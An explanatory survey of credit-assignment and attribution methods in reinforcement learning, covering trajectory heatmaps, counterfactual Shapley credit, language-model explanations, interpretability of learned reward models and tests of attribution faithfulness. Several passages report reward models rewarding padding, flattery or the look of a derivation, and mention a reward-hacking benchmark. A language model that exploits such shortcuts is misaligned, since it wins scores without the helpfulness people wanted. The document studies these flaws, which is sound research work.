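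### Weights for each variable, step and value

For agents, the trajectory map has a form that people can plot. It adds up one contribution for each variable at each step:

`Z = sum over variables j and steps t of h_jt(value of j at step t)`

Each function h is a weighted sum of evenly spaced Gaussian kernels (bell curves). Their positions and widths are fixed in advance, and the method learns only their weights. In a variable's heatmap, the horizontal axis is time, the vertical axis is the variable's value, and the colour is the contribution to Z.

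A 2024 linear version of the method learns one slope for each variable and step. Like ACE's linear weights, it can miss the squared effect of a2 in the running example, which the kernels can represent. But because the contributions are added together, they can't represent every combination of variables. If a tight grip helped only while the robot held something, the map could show at most the average effect of a tight grip at each step.

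### A pendulum that swings better one way

The first test uses Pendulum, the task with the swinging rod, in episodes of 200 steps. The researchers shift the torque during the first 75 steps and explain the total reward from the remaining 125. They run 100 episodes with each of 100,000 sequences of shifts, for a total of ten million episodes per agent.

For one trained agent, the trajectory map separates two kinds of episode. The agent earns higher rewards when the rod starts at the bottom right and swings clockwise than when it starts at the bottom left and swings anticlockwise. Average rewards from the two starting regions confirm this difference. The task is symmetrical, so the difference must come from the agent.

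The linear version did not show this. Its main result was that tilting away from upright late in an episode goes with low rewards. We learn little about the agent from that, because the reward formula subtracts the square of the angle at every step.

For a second agent, the shift map indicates that a more negative torque would increase the return. Kekić and colleagues examined the episodes and found that this agent often failed to hold the rod upright, letting it tip over in the positive direction and then pushing it through a full turn. A more negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping, and the linear version also indicated a more negative torque. Kekić and colleagues report that the effect is strongest towards the end of the episode. According to their appendix, however, the shifts stop after step 75, so the shift map provides no evidence about later steps.

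### Where the table tennis robot misses

The second test is a simulated robot arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles, which must return a ball to a target on the other side of the table. The agent gets its only reward at the end of the episode. If it hits the ball, the reward is higher the closer the ball lands to the target. If it misses, it gets a penalty equal to the smallest distance between racket and ball. The test again ran for ten million episodes, which took about 3,400 hours of processor time.

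The clearest pattern is in the joint that swings the arm. Rewards tend to be high when the arm swings back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low when the arm swings forward too early. The maps for the ball's position show that balls are harder to return if they fly towards the outer edge of the table or bounce close to the net.

As a check, the researchers plotted where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More passed above it than below, and more passed on the side towards the edge of the table, which supports the findings about difficult balls. However, shifting the robot's muscles can't change the path of an incoming ball, so these findings come from natural variation between launches, not from the interventions.

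The right-hand side of the heatmaps calls for some caution because the researchers filled the steps between the end of each episode and step 150 with zeros. An episode usually ends between steps 90 and 100 if the robot hits the ball, and between steps 125 and 135 if it misses. Nonzero values between steps 100 and 125 are therefore a sign that the robot has already missed, and a strong colour there could show the result of a failure instead of its cause. The finding about the swing is more reliable because it concerns the time before the ball arrives.

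### The same luck with a different action

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, published in July 2026, explains the outcome of a single episode. Its method replays the episode in a simulator with some actions changed, tries to keep everything else the same, including chance events, and computes credit from the difference between the two returns. Since several actions may matter together, it treats the actions at different steps as the players in a Shapley calculation. For any set of steps, it replaces the agent's actions with ones newly sampled from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own.

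The researchers illustrate the problem with SkillLuck, a 100-step task. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the agent gets 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever it does. The actions in between have no effect. A sound method should credit the first and last actions on the skill branch and never credit the last action on the luck branch.

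We can work out the credits for an agent that acts at random, leaving out discounting and the extra noise in the experiments:

| Episode | First action | Last action |
|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, correct last action | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, average over good and bad luck | 0 | 0 |

The credits in the first row add up to 0.5, the difference between the return of 1 and the random agent's average of 0.5. The last action gets more credit because it alone can turn success into failure.

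Other methods go wrong in different ways:

- **Discounted returns** give more credit to actions shortly before a reward, whether or not they caused it.
- **The advantage** correctly gives the last action on the luck branch 0. But it averages over later actions, and a random agent can expect 0.5 from either branch, so the first action gets 0 on the skill branch too.
- **RUDDER** mixes the agent's influence with chance, as in the two-step example.
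- **Hindsight Credit Assignment**, a method from 2019, compares how likely an action was before and after the final state is known. In SkillLuck, both branches end with the same observation, so the final state doesn't reveal which branch the agent took.

The researchers built the credits into a version of PPO, called φ-PPO, and ran each method 50 times. Without extra noise, several older methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, φ-PPO did best and ordinary PPO failed. In a related 100-step task where only the first action mattered and the noise level was 10, φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs and PPO in about 5%. The replay doubled the simulation needed for each episode, but the agent needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

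### How much luck the replay keeps

The replay reuses the recorded chance events only while its state and action match the recording. Once they differ, the simulator draws new ones. In the two-step episode above, s1 was 2 higher than expected at step two. A replay with a different a1 at step one draws a new s1, so this luck disappears. On average, the first step gets a credit of 9.5 and the second gets 0. If the replay kept the luck, the first step would get 3.5, of which 2.5 comes from a1 and 1 from avoiding the average penalty for a2. The other 6 of the 9.5 come from luck, which the method credits to the agent.

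The researchers justify the new draws by assuming that chance events are independent for different states and actions. They point out that any Markov decision process can be described this way. Other descriptions of the same process predict the same average rewards but give different credits for a single episode. Good and bad luck cancel over many episodes, so the agent can still learn from the credits, but they don't cancel in a heatmap of one episode.

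The spread of credit over the steps also depends on the baseline policy. In DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is a random agent, nearly all the steps get similar credit, because one mistake would spoil the sequence. When the baseline is an agent that knows the way but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none. In both cases, picking up the key gets about as much credit as opening the door, although neither brings an immediate reward.

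The method needs a simulator that can restart from a recorded state, so it cannot be used with most records of patients or customers. Performance also declined as sequences grew towards 25 steps in a task where every action had to be correct. Almost every replay with random changes failed, so the replays gave little information about individual actions.

### Credit from a language model's explanation

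Explanatory World Models, the framework in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), avoids replays by asking a language model which earlier events explain an outcome. In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the record of an episode and lists contributing events, each with a weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm then divides the reward among these events in proportion to their weights. It can also divide each event's share among the earlier events that explain it.

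In Crafter, a survival game, one episode had a return of 4: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first round of explanations moved these amounts from the end of the episode to the three achievements. The second moved credit to the actions that made those achievements possible, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. The credits shown therefore depend on how many rounds the user chooses.

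The language model can cite only events that occurred earlier in the episode, and the algorithm keeps the total reward unchanged. These two checks prevent invented events and invented rewards, but an irrelevant earlier event would pass both.

WordCraft, a game in which the agent combines objects to make new ones, is a better test because its recipes are known. Corcoll and colleagues compared the language model with a perfect explainer that identifies the true recipe steps. On the harder version, agents trained with the language model's explanations came close to the return of agents trained with the perfect explainer. PPO did only slightly better than chance, and agents trained with Qu and colleagues' method, which uses code written by a language model, barely learned.

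This still compares returns, not the explanations themselves. Language models also likely have information about making tools from wood and stone, but may have much less about an unfamiliar machine. One of the paper's prompts includes an instruction to consider whether the outcome would be less expected without an event. The model generates its answer from general knowledge, without removing the event in the simulator and rerunning the episode.

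## Attribution when the reward comes from a learned model

The robot tasks and games above have hand-written reward functions, so researchers can in principle compare an attribution with the formula. Nobody can write such a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Developers of language models therefore often train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

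Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe the usual training. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and predicts people's choice between two answers from the difference:

`P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r1 - r2)))`

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the probability that it is preferred is about 88%. Adding 5 points to every answer to a prompt would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a single score has no natural zero. Attributions are therefore easier to interpret when they explain the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

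A learned reward model has no explicit formula, so we have no list of the variables that truly determine the reward. An attribution can show what the model responds to, but not whether people wanted it to respond to that. Knowing what it responds to still matters because the language model will learn to produce whatever scores highly. If longer answers happened to win more often in the training data, the reward model may favor length, and the language model may learn to write long answers.

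The analyst can feed any text into the reward model and read off the score, which is easier than relying on records of how variables happened to vary. But useful variables are hard to find. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Most tokens mean little outside their context. Properties of the whole text, such as politeness and length, are more meaningful but hard to change one at a time, since a politer answer is usually also longer.

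Liu and colleagues explain a high score by searching for a small set of training comparisons whose features, when averaged with weights, reproduce the answer's features. This method attributes the score to training data rather than to variables, so it can show where a preference came from but not which words in the answer triggered it.

### Saliency maps of learned rewards

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, were among the first to apply saliency maps to learned rewards. They trained their networks to reproduce the true reward of simple environments rather than human preferences, so they could check what the networks had learned.

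In one environment, a goal appears at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a small grid, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the goal. The network receives an image from before the move and one from after it. To compute the reward properly, it would have to find the goal in the first image, because the agent hides it in the second. But the saliency map, which shows how strongly the reward changes with each pixel, was bright almost only in the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible there. They tested this with images they had altered by hand:

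| Change to the image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal removed | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Second goal added, agent covers the first | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | Negative |

The map had suggested where to look, and the altered images showed what rule the network followed.

In the heatmap for the Atari game Seaquest, the brightest region was the score display. The network could predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels. In Breakout, the ball was brightest, because the displayed score changes one step too late to help. When the researchers removed the display, the Seaquest reward became much noisier and the Breakout reward stayed the same.

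These errors reduced performance less than we might expect. In a version of the grid with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values are wrong, but reaching a goal still gave the highest reward, and agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest without the display, an agent trained on the noisy reward reached a return of 540, compared with 712 with the display. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, with returns falling from 1,746 to 934.

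A saliency map treats all changes in the reward as equally important, but an agent's behaviour depends mainly on which outcomes have higher rewards. A learned reward that relies on a shortcut could still be disastrous in other environments. Michaud and colleagues point out that if some object made all the goals disappear, the learned reward would send the agent to that object.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by learning the reward as a decision tree, which people can read directly. But *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable reward models can perform worse, so it explains the reward function after training instead.

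### Adding up the parts of a reward model

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) studies reward models for language with a software library of the same name. It attributes the reward to the network's internal components instead of its inputs.

Each of the two models tested has 32 layers, and each layer has two components. An attention component moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Every component adds a vector to a running total. At the last token, the reward head multiplies this total, h, by a fixed weight vector w:

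`reward = w·h + b`

`h = embedding + attention_0 + MLP_0 + ... + attention_31 + MLP_31`

Since h is a sum of component vectors, the reward is also a sum, and each component's share is w multiplied by its vector. The shares are approximate because Nadaf leaves out the network's rescaling of h before the reward head.

Activation patching runs the network on the preferred answer, replaces one component's output with its output for the rejected answer, recomputes the later components, and records the change in reward.

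A small invented network shows how the two can disagree. It has three components, which run in the order A, B, C:

- A writes a signal e, which is 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one. The reward head ignores this signal, but B and C use it.
- B adds 4e to the reward.
- C adds 6e minus whatever B added.

The preferred answer gets 0 + 4 + 2 = 6, and the rejected one gets 0.

| Component | Share of the reward | Drop in reward when patched |
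|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

B has the largest share, but removing it has no effect because C compensates. A has no share, but everything depends on it. C's share and effect match because no later component can change in response to its removal.

Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a single score, and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, which combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt. For ArmoRM, the library uses the average of the 19 weight vectors. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP in the network was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers.

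Patching all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, and the comparison used one pair from each category. The table shows the rank correlation between the sizes of the shares and those of the patching effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
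| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but almost no patching effect. The first two MLPs had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 and 11.53. Nadaf concludes that the shares are suitable for exploration but do not predict causal importance and cannot replace patching for causal claims.

### How far the negative result reaches

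The invented network confirms that this conclusion is right in principle. The measured correlations are weaker evidence for it, partly because they come from three pairs per model, a limit that Nadaf acknowledges.

As with C, only the rescaling and the reward head come after the last MLP, so replacing its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly the MLP's share. Nadaf attributes the tiny effects of late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate, but nothing after the last MLP could compensate for a change in its output.

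The more likely cause is how the library handles answers of different lengths. It replaces a component's output only at the positions that both texts have. If the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original values, and the reward head uses only that token. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, however large its share. Patching early components still affects the reward because later attention carries the changes forward to the last token. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the pairs, so we can't tell how many of the correlations this affects.

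The effects of the early components are also suspiciously large. The rewards for two answers in the helpfulness category differ by 6.4 points on average, yet patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30. The replacement mixes two texts word by word and may create a state that no real answer would produce. The library includes a form of patching that flags such states, but the comparison used ordinary patching.

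In a larger comparison, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested 116 internal features by directly changing their strength. Shapley-based importance correlated only weakly with the size of the effect (0.26 to 0.28) and not reliably with its direction. The study did not test reward models, but it suggests that the sign of a Shapley-based attribution deserves even less trust than its size.

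Nadaf also measured how Skywork responds to properties of an answer with two methods, which gave opposite results. The first finds a direction inside the network that separates, for example, confident answers from others, and adds it to the running total. This raised the reward for confidence, verbosity and agreement. The second compares pairs of written answers, and the more confident, longer and more flattering answers scored lower. It used only two or three pairs for each property, so its results may be due to chance. The first method's directions seem doubtful too, because those for confidence and hedging both raised the reward, although the two are near opposites. Both directions may contain some other property that they have in common.

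If the two methods still disagreed when tested on more pairs, the written answers would better predict what a language model will learn, because the model can change its text but not the reward model's internals.

### Reasons in words, tested by rewriting

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. The language model receives the prompt, both answers and the reward model's ranking of them, then writes short reasons, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

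Another language model tests each reason by rewriting the answers. It adds the feature the reason names to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. Both rewrites should change as little else as possible. He and colleagues train the explainer to prefer reasons that pass both tests over reasons that don't.

They compared it with Contrastive Explanations, a 2024 method that changes answers along a fixed list of attributes, such as clarity and correctness. GPT-4o selected three of these attributes for each pair. In a further comparison, GPT-4o wrote its own reasons. The table shows how often a reason passed both tests, across 300 new pairs with three reasons each. The ranges cover three explainer models.

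| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o's own reasons | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

Open-ended reasons clearly do better, and they can name features that nobody thought to put on a list. But part of the gap may arise because the procedure rejects a reason before rewriting if the two answers don't clearly differ in it, and broad attributes such as clarity may often fail at that point. If rewriting moved the score up or down at random, each direction would succeed about half the time, but the fixed list managed only 25% to 30%. A success rate for random edits of the same size would make these figures easier to judge, but He and colleagues report only the quality of random edits, not their effect on the score.

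Even the best explainer's reasons sound right but fail at least one of the two tests more than half the time. For FsfairX, a judge given a single reason could tell which answer had scored higher in 92% of cases, but 48% of the reasons passed both tests. A reason can therefore describe the winning answer correctly without explaining why it won. Once trained, the explainer needs no rewriting, so it takes less work than the fixed list, but a user who needs to rely on a particular reason should still run the two tests.

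In one of the paper's examples, the explanation reveals that RM-Mistral-7B was rewarding the appearance of a derivation. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The model gave 4.8 points to a step-by-step answer that arrives at 24 and 2.4 points to a bare answer of 4, though both are wrong. Removing the steps from the longer answer lowered its score by 3.6 points.

Other examples show that changing only one thing is hard. To test "Directly answers the question before providing additional context", the rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" to an answer about cattle, and the score rose by 2.7 points. But the original answer had wrongly suggested that cattle have wings, so the new sentence also made it more accurate. Removing the direct opening from the other answer, which was accurate throughout, lowered its score by only 1.3 points.

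Edits are cleaner in mathematics because the final answer is the feature that should matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaces correct final answers with wrong ones to check whether the reward falls, and wrong answers with correct ones to check whether it rises. The reward from the paper's own model consistently moved in the right direction.

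He et al. also used their explanations to improve reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspicious preferences, including preferences for padding, formal wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these features to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those answers. The model's score rose from 70.2 to 78.7 on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features can mislead a reward model. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations.

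### Heatmaps over tokens

A heatmap can also colour each token of an answer by its contribution to the score. In the simplest case, the answer is a single token, which receives the whole score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks single-token answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely among ten reward models, even between models from the same developer. A token heatmap therefore shows how one reward model scores an answer, not what people prefer in general.

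For longer answers, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP and LIME. Both methods hide different sets of tokens and fit a simple additive model to the resulting scores. The paper uses the heatmap to divide the score among the tokens during training. In its published example, nearly all versions give a large share to the final token. Koo and colleagues suspect this is because the reward model learned to produce its score there. They also write that such maps often fail to match what people consider relevant. A mismatch alone doesn't make a map wrong, since the reward model may respond to things that people would ignore.

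Before dividing the score, they convert the attributions into positive shares that add up to 1. Attributions of 2, 0 and −2 become shares of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the token that lowered the score now receives a small part of it. If the whole answer scored −4, the most helpful token would get the largest penalty, −3.5. *Grad2Reward* (2026) applies the same conversion to the decisions of a language model judge, so its token rewards also lose the signs of the attributions.

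Koo and colleagues prove that additive attributions leave the best policy unchanged. When the shares add up to the original score, this follows because every complete answer earns the same total as before. Random shares with the same total would also leave the best policy unchanged, so the proof doesn't support any particular heatmap. The training results were mixed. On one data set, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's in 54% of comparisons with SHAP shares and 49% when the whole score came at the end. On another data set, the figures were 54% and 58%.

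Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a reward model that scores each step of a solution. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a neutral token replaces it. Testing every token separately would take too long, so they estimate all the influences at once from slopes:

`influence = slope of the score at the token * (token - neutral token)`

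Here each token stands for the vector that represents it in the network. The estimate is exact only if the score changes linearly. In the running example, replacing a2 = 2 with 0 removes a penalty of 4, but the slope at 2 is −4, so the estimate is −4·2 = −8, twice the true influence. Wu and colleagues don't report how close their estimates come to the results of exact replacement.

They judge the method by how well it trains language models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer alone, 50.6% when each token also received its step's score, and 53.8% when influential tokens received a larger share of that score. Accuracy depended strongly on the choice of neutral token. With the end-of-reply token, it was 50.3%, so the attribution no longer helped.

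The best version ignores the sign of a token's influence, so in a step with a positive score, a token that lowered the score gets the same extra reward as one that raised it by the same amount. A version that kept the signs reached only 52.6%, although its heatmap contains more information. Good training results are therefore a poor test of a token heatmap, as high returns were of GRD's masks.

A more direct test is whether low scores fall on actual mistakes. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learn a score for each token from examples of expert reasoning instead of preferences. The scores located faulty reasoning with up to 86.1% accuracy. The training data included expert solutions with deliberate errors, so accuracy may be lower for unfamiliar kinds of mistake. However, training with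 rewards for every token often worked poorly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4% of school mathematics problems after training this way, compared with 85.8% when the learned reward came only from the last token.

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) changes a single token in a correct solution and measures how the score at every position responds. The network had learned from one reward per solution, yet its scores contained information about which positions were wrong. The paper distinguishes this sensitivity from a full account of each token's credit. Such a heatmap is better evidence that a token caused a failure than that it caused a success, because one wrong token in the answer can make a solution fail, whereas success depends on more than one correct token.

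## How to test whether an attribution is right

Researchers usually check a reward heatmap by training an agent with it or by judging whether the picture makes sense. Both checks are weak, because a heatmap can predict the reward well, help an agent learn and look plausible, yet still be wrong about the reward. Better tests differ in what they examine, which may be the reward function, the model that predicts the reward, the method that produced the heatmap, or the people who read it.

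### A wrong heatmap that looks right

In the running example, the reward is `r = 3*s1 + a1 - a2^2 + noise`, and s2 is a noisy copy of s1 that never enters the reward. Suppose a model handles both action variables correctly, but its mask keeps s2 and drops s1. The model then gives s2 the weight that best makes up for the missing variable:

`weight of s2 = Cov(3*s1, s2) / Var(s2) = 3/1.25 = 2.4`

`variance explained by s2 = 2.4^2 * 1.25 = 7.2`

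Since s1 contributes a variance of 9 to the reward, the model still explains 80% of it. With m = 0, the model explains 78% of the variance in the reward as a whole, and noise would limit even a perfect model to 92%. Someone who didn't know the formula would have little reason to doubt the heatmap, although its dark cell for s2 and its blank cell for s1 are both wrong.

We can detect the error by changing one variable at a time and holding the others fixed. When we raise s2 by 1, the model predicts 2.4 more reward, but the actual reward doesn't change. When we raise s1 by 1, the actual reward rises by 3, but the model predicts no change.

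Holding the second sensor, s2, fixed matters. If we raise s1 by 1 and let s2 respond as usual, s2 also rises by 1. The reward then rises by 3 and the prediction by 2.4, so the wrong model seems nearly right.

| Check | Result | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict new rewards | 78% of the variance explained, out of a possible 92% | No |
| Hide s2 from the model | Error variance rises from 2.8 to 10 | No |
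| Shuffle the rewards and retrain | The cell for s2 fades, as it should | No |
| Retrain from other random starts | Some runs may keep s1 instead | Perhaps |
| Raise s2 by 1 and hold s1 fixed | Predicted change 2.4, real change 0 | Yes |
| Compare with the formula | s2 is not in it | Yes |

### Why better learning is weak evidence

An agent could learn well from this model's predictions. An action that raises s1 by 1 also raises s2 by 1 on average, so the model predicts a gain of 2.4 where the true gain is 3, and the agent still learns that the action is good.

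The mistake affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can change s2, the second sensor's reading, without changing s1. If another action raised s2 by 2 in this way, the model would predict a gain of 4.8, and the agent would prefer that action to the one that earns reward. In a task with no such action, you could not tell from the returns that the heatmap is wrong.

Higher returns may also come from something other than the heatmap, because many methods change several things at once. ACE, for example, also resets its networks. A correct heatmap may not raise returns, for example if the agent already learns to ignore irrelevant variables without it.

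A fairer comparison is to train a second group of agents with a heatmap of the same size whose cells are in random order. If they learn equally well, the choice of variables didn't matter. If they learn worse, the original heatmap contains useful information, but that information could still come from stand-ins such as s2.

### Comparing the heatmap with a known formula

When the reward function is handwritten, we can work out the correct attribution and compare it with the method's output. The correct attribution depends on what the cells stand for, and often on a baseline, the input that counts as "nothing happening". *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of small test models with known formulas, therefore calculates its correct attributions relative to a baseline. In the running example, the share of a2 = 2 is −4 relative to a baseline of 0 and −3 relative to the average penalty. A method that uses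 one baseline would fail a test that uses the other, although both numbers are correct.

Even a published reward formula may not determine the correct attribution for every cell of a heatmap, as with the forward speed in Ant's reward. Simple formulas are also easy tests, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on a learned reward model with billions of parameters.

In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) try to provide a test object that is both complicated and fully known. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 games console in software, in two programming languages. Both versions exactly reproduce the reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 supported games. Both also provide gradients, so gradient-based attribution methods can run on them. A researcher can use such a method to find which byte of a game's program affects a pixel, then check the answer against the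 program itself.

In a 2017 experiment, two neuroscientists applied the standard methods of their field to a simulated microprocessor. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but didn't reveal how the chip works.

So far, Maier and colleagues have only shown that such checks are feasible, using the path from the joystick to the screen. They haven't ranked any attribution methods. The slopes are substitutes, because the console's real logic switches between zeros and ones and has no useful slopes. A more direct check would change the byte and run the game again. Although the console is fully known, an agent that learns to play on it is still a neural network that nobody fully understands.

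### Changing a variable in the simulator

If the formula is unknown or hard to interpret, a simulator can still show what affects the reward:

1. Save the simulator's state, including its random number generator.
2. Run one step with the recorded action and note the reward.
3. Restore the saved state, change one variable, and run the step again with the same random numbers.
4. Repeat this in many states, with changes of several sizes.

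If the two rewards differ, the variable affects the reward in that state. If they are equal, the variable may still affect it. For example, changing a2 from −1 to 1 leaves the penalty at 1, although a2 matters. A test can also miss a variable that matters in only a few states. If it matters in 5% of states, a test of 20 randomly chosen states will miss it 36% of the time, and a test of 60 will miss it about 5% of the time.

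These steps test the reward of a single step. To test an effect on the return, we have to let the episode continue.

Some variables are hard to change separately, such as the joint angles of a robot's arm and the position of its hand. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) uses the term "fat-hand" for interventions that accidentally change something else that matters. For instance, moving a game character also changes its distance from every enemy.

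### Testing saliency maps by altering the game

Atrey and colleagues first searched 90 papers for claims about game-playing agents' behaviour based on saliency maps, and found 46 in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent focuses on, and in 40 they also explained what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experiments. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver and "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

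They then tested three explanations with ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the state of the game directly.

Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of how agents play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. According to this explanation, agents learn to aim at a tunnel, a gap through which the ball can get behind the wall. The tunnel was bright in the saliency map, which seemed to support this. If the explanation were right, the tunnel should stay bright when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it dimmed when they shifted the bricks left and brightened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern either.

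In heatmaps for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, so the agent may have been using the score to find its way around the board. To test this, researchers changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the change, but the brightness of the score followed nearly the same curve in every version. Brightness therefore didn't show how much the score affected the agent, and the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

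The third explanation was that the Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close. In 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies was somewhat brighter on the heatmap when it was nearer (a correlation of −0.28 between brightness and distance), and another was slightly brighter when it was further away. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance.

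Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. Their experiments are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. The Breakout map may accurately record how the network responded to certain pixels in one frame, but it was a mistake to infer a general strategy from it. All three tests concern the agent's choices, so they don't show how well a saliency map would identify the variables in a reward function.

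### Hiding a variable from the model

Many benchmarks change the network's input but not the game itself. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares attribution methods this way. It replaces the variables with the highest attributions with a reference value, such as zero, and checks whether the agent still chooses the same action. It then does the same for the variables with the lowest attributions. If the attributions are good, the first replacement should change the agent's choices a lot and the second only a little.

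The result depends on the value used to replace a variable. In Cart Pole, one of the benchmark's six games, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and an angle of zero means the pole is upright. Replacing the angle with zero therefore falsely indicates to the agent that the pole is upright, instead of hiding the angle.

XRL-Bench also measures stability, which is high if similar inputs get similar attributions. High stability doesn't show that the attributions are right, because a method that returned the same heatmap for every input would be perfectly stable.

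Hiding a variable tests whether the model uses it, so the test can't show that the model uses the wrong variable. In the running example, hiding s2 makes the wrong model's predictions much worse, which confirms that this model relies on s2. For a learned reward model, this may be exactly what we want to know. The test is still worth running because an attribution can fail it. The component shares in *reward-lens* failed when Nadaf compared them with the effects of patching.

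Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, apply a similar test to explanations in words. Their benchmark uses the survival game Crafter and three agents with different rewards: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. For each of 41 questions about an agent, a language model writes an explanation. A second language model uses the explanation to make five predictions, such as what the agent would do if it had no iron. The researchers then edit the state to match each prediction's condition and run the agent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

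| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output of the attribution tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model with the tools' output | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that also reviews its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Language model that tests its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model made the tools' output much easier to read but no more accurate, and asking it to reflect on its draft didn't help much. Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, improved accuracy much more. It splits the draft into separate claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the agent, and removes those that fail.

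We might expect FAX to do well on this benchmark because it checks its claims with the same kind of edit. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with a rating of how informative the explanation is. FAX scored 0.90 for informativeness, about the same as the other versions that used a language model.

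### Randomising the model and repeating the training

Another test checks whether the heatmap depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and computed the saliency maps again. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the labels. A map that explains what the original network learned should change in both cases.

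Maps made with plain gradients and with GradCAM changed when the weights were randomized, while those made with Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. The latter resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no learning. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after many layers had been randomized, so someone who only looked at the pictures might not have noticed that the signs of the attributions no longer matched the original.

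*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed. So a method that fails the test on one data set may still be useful on others.

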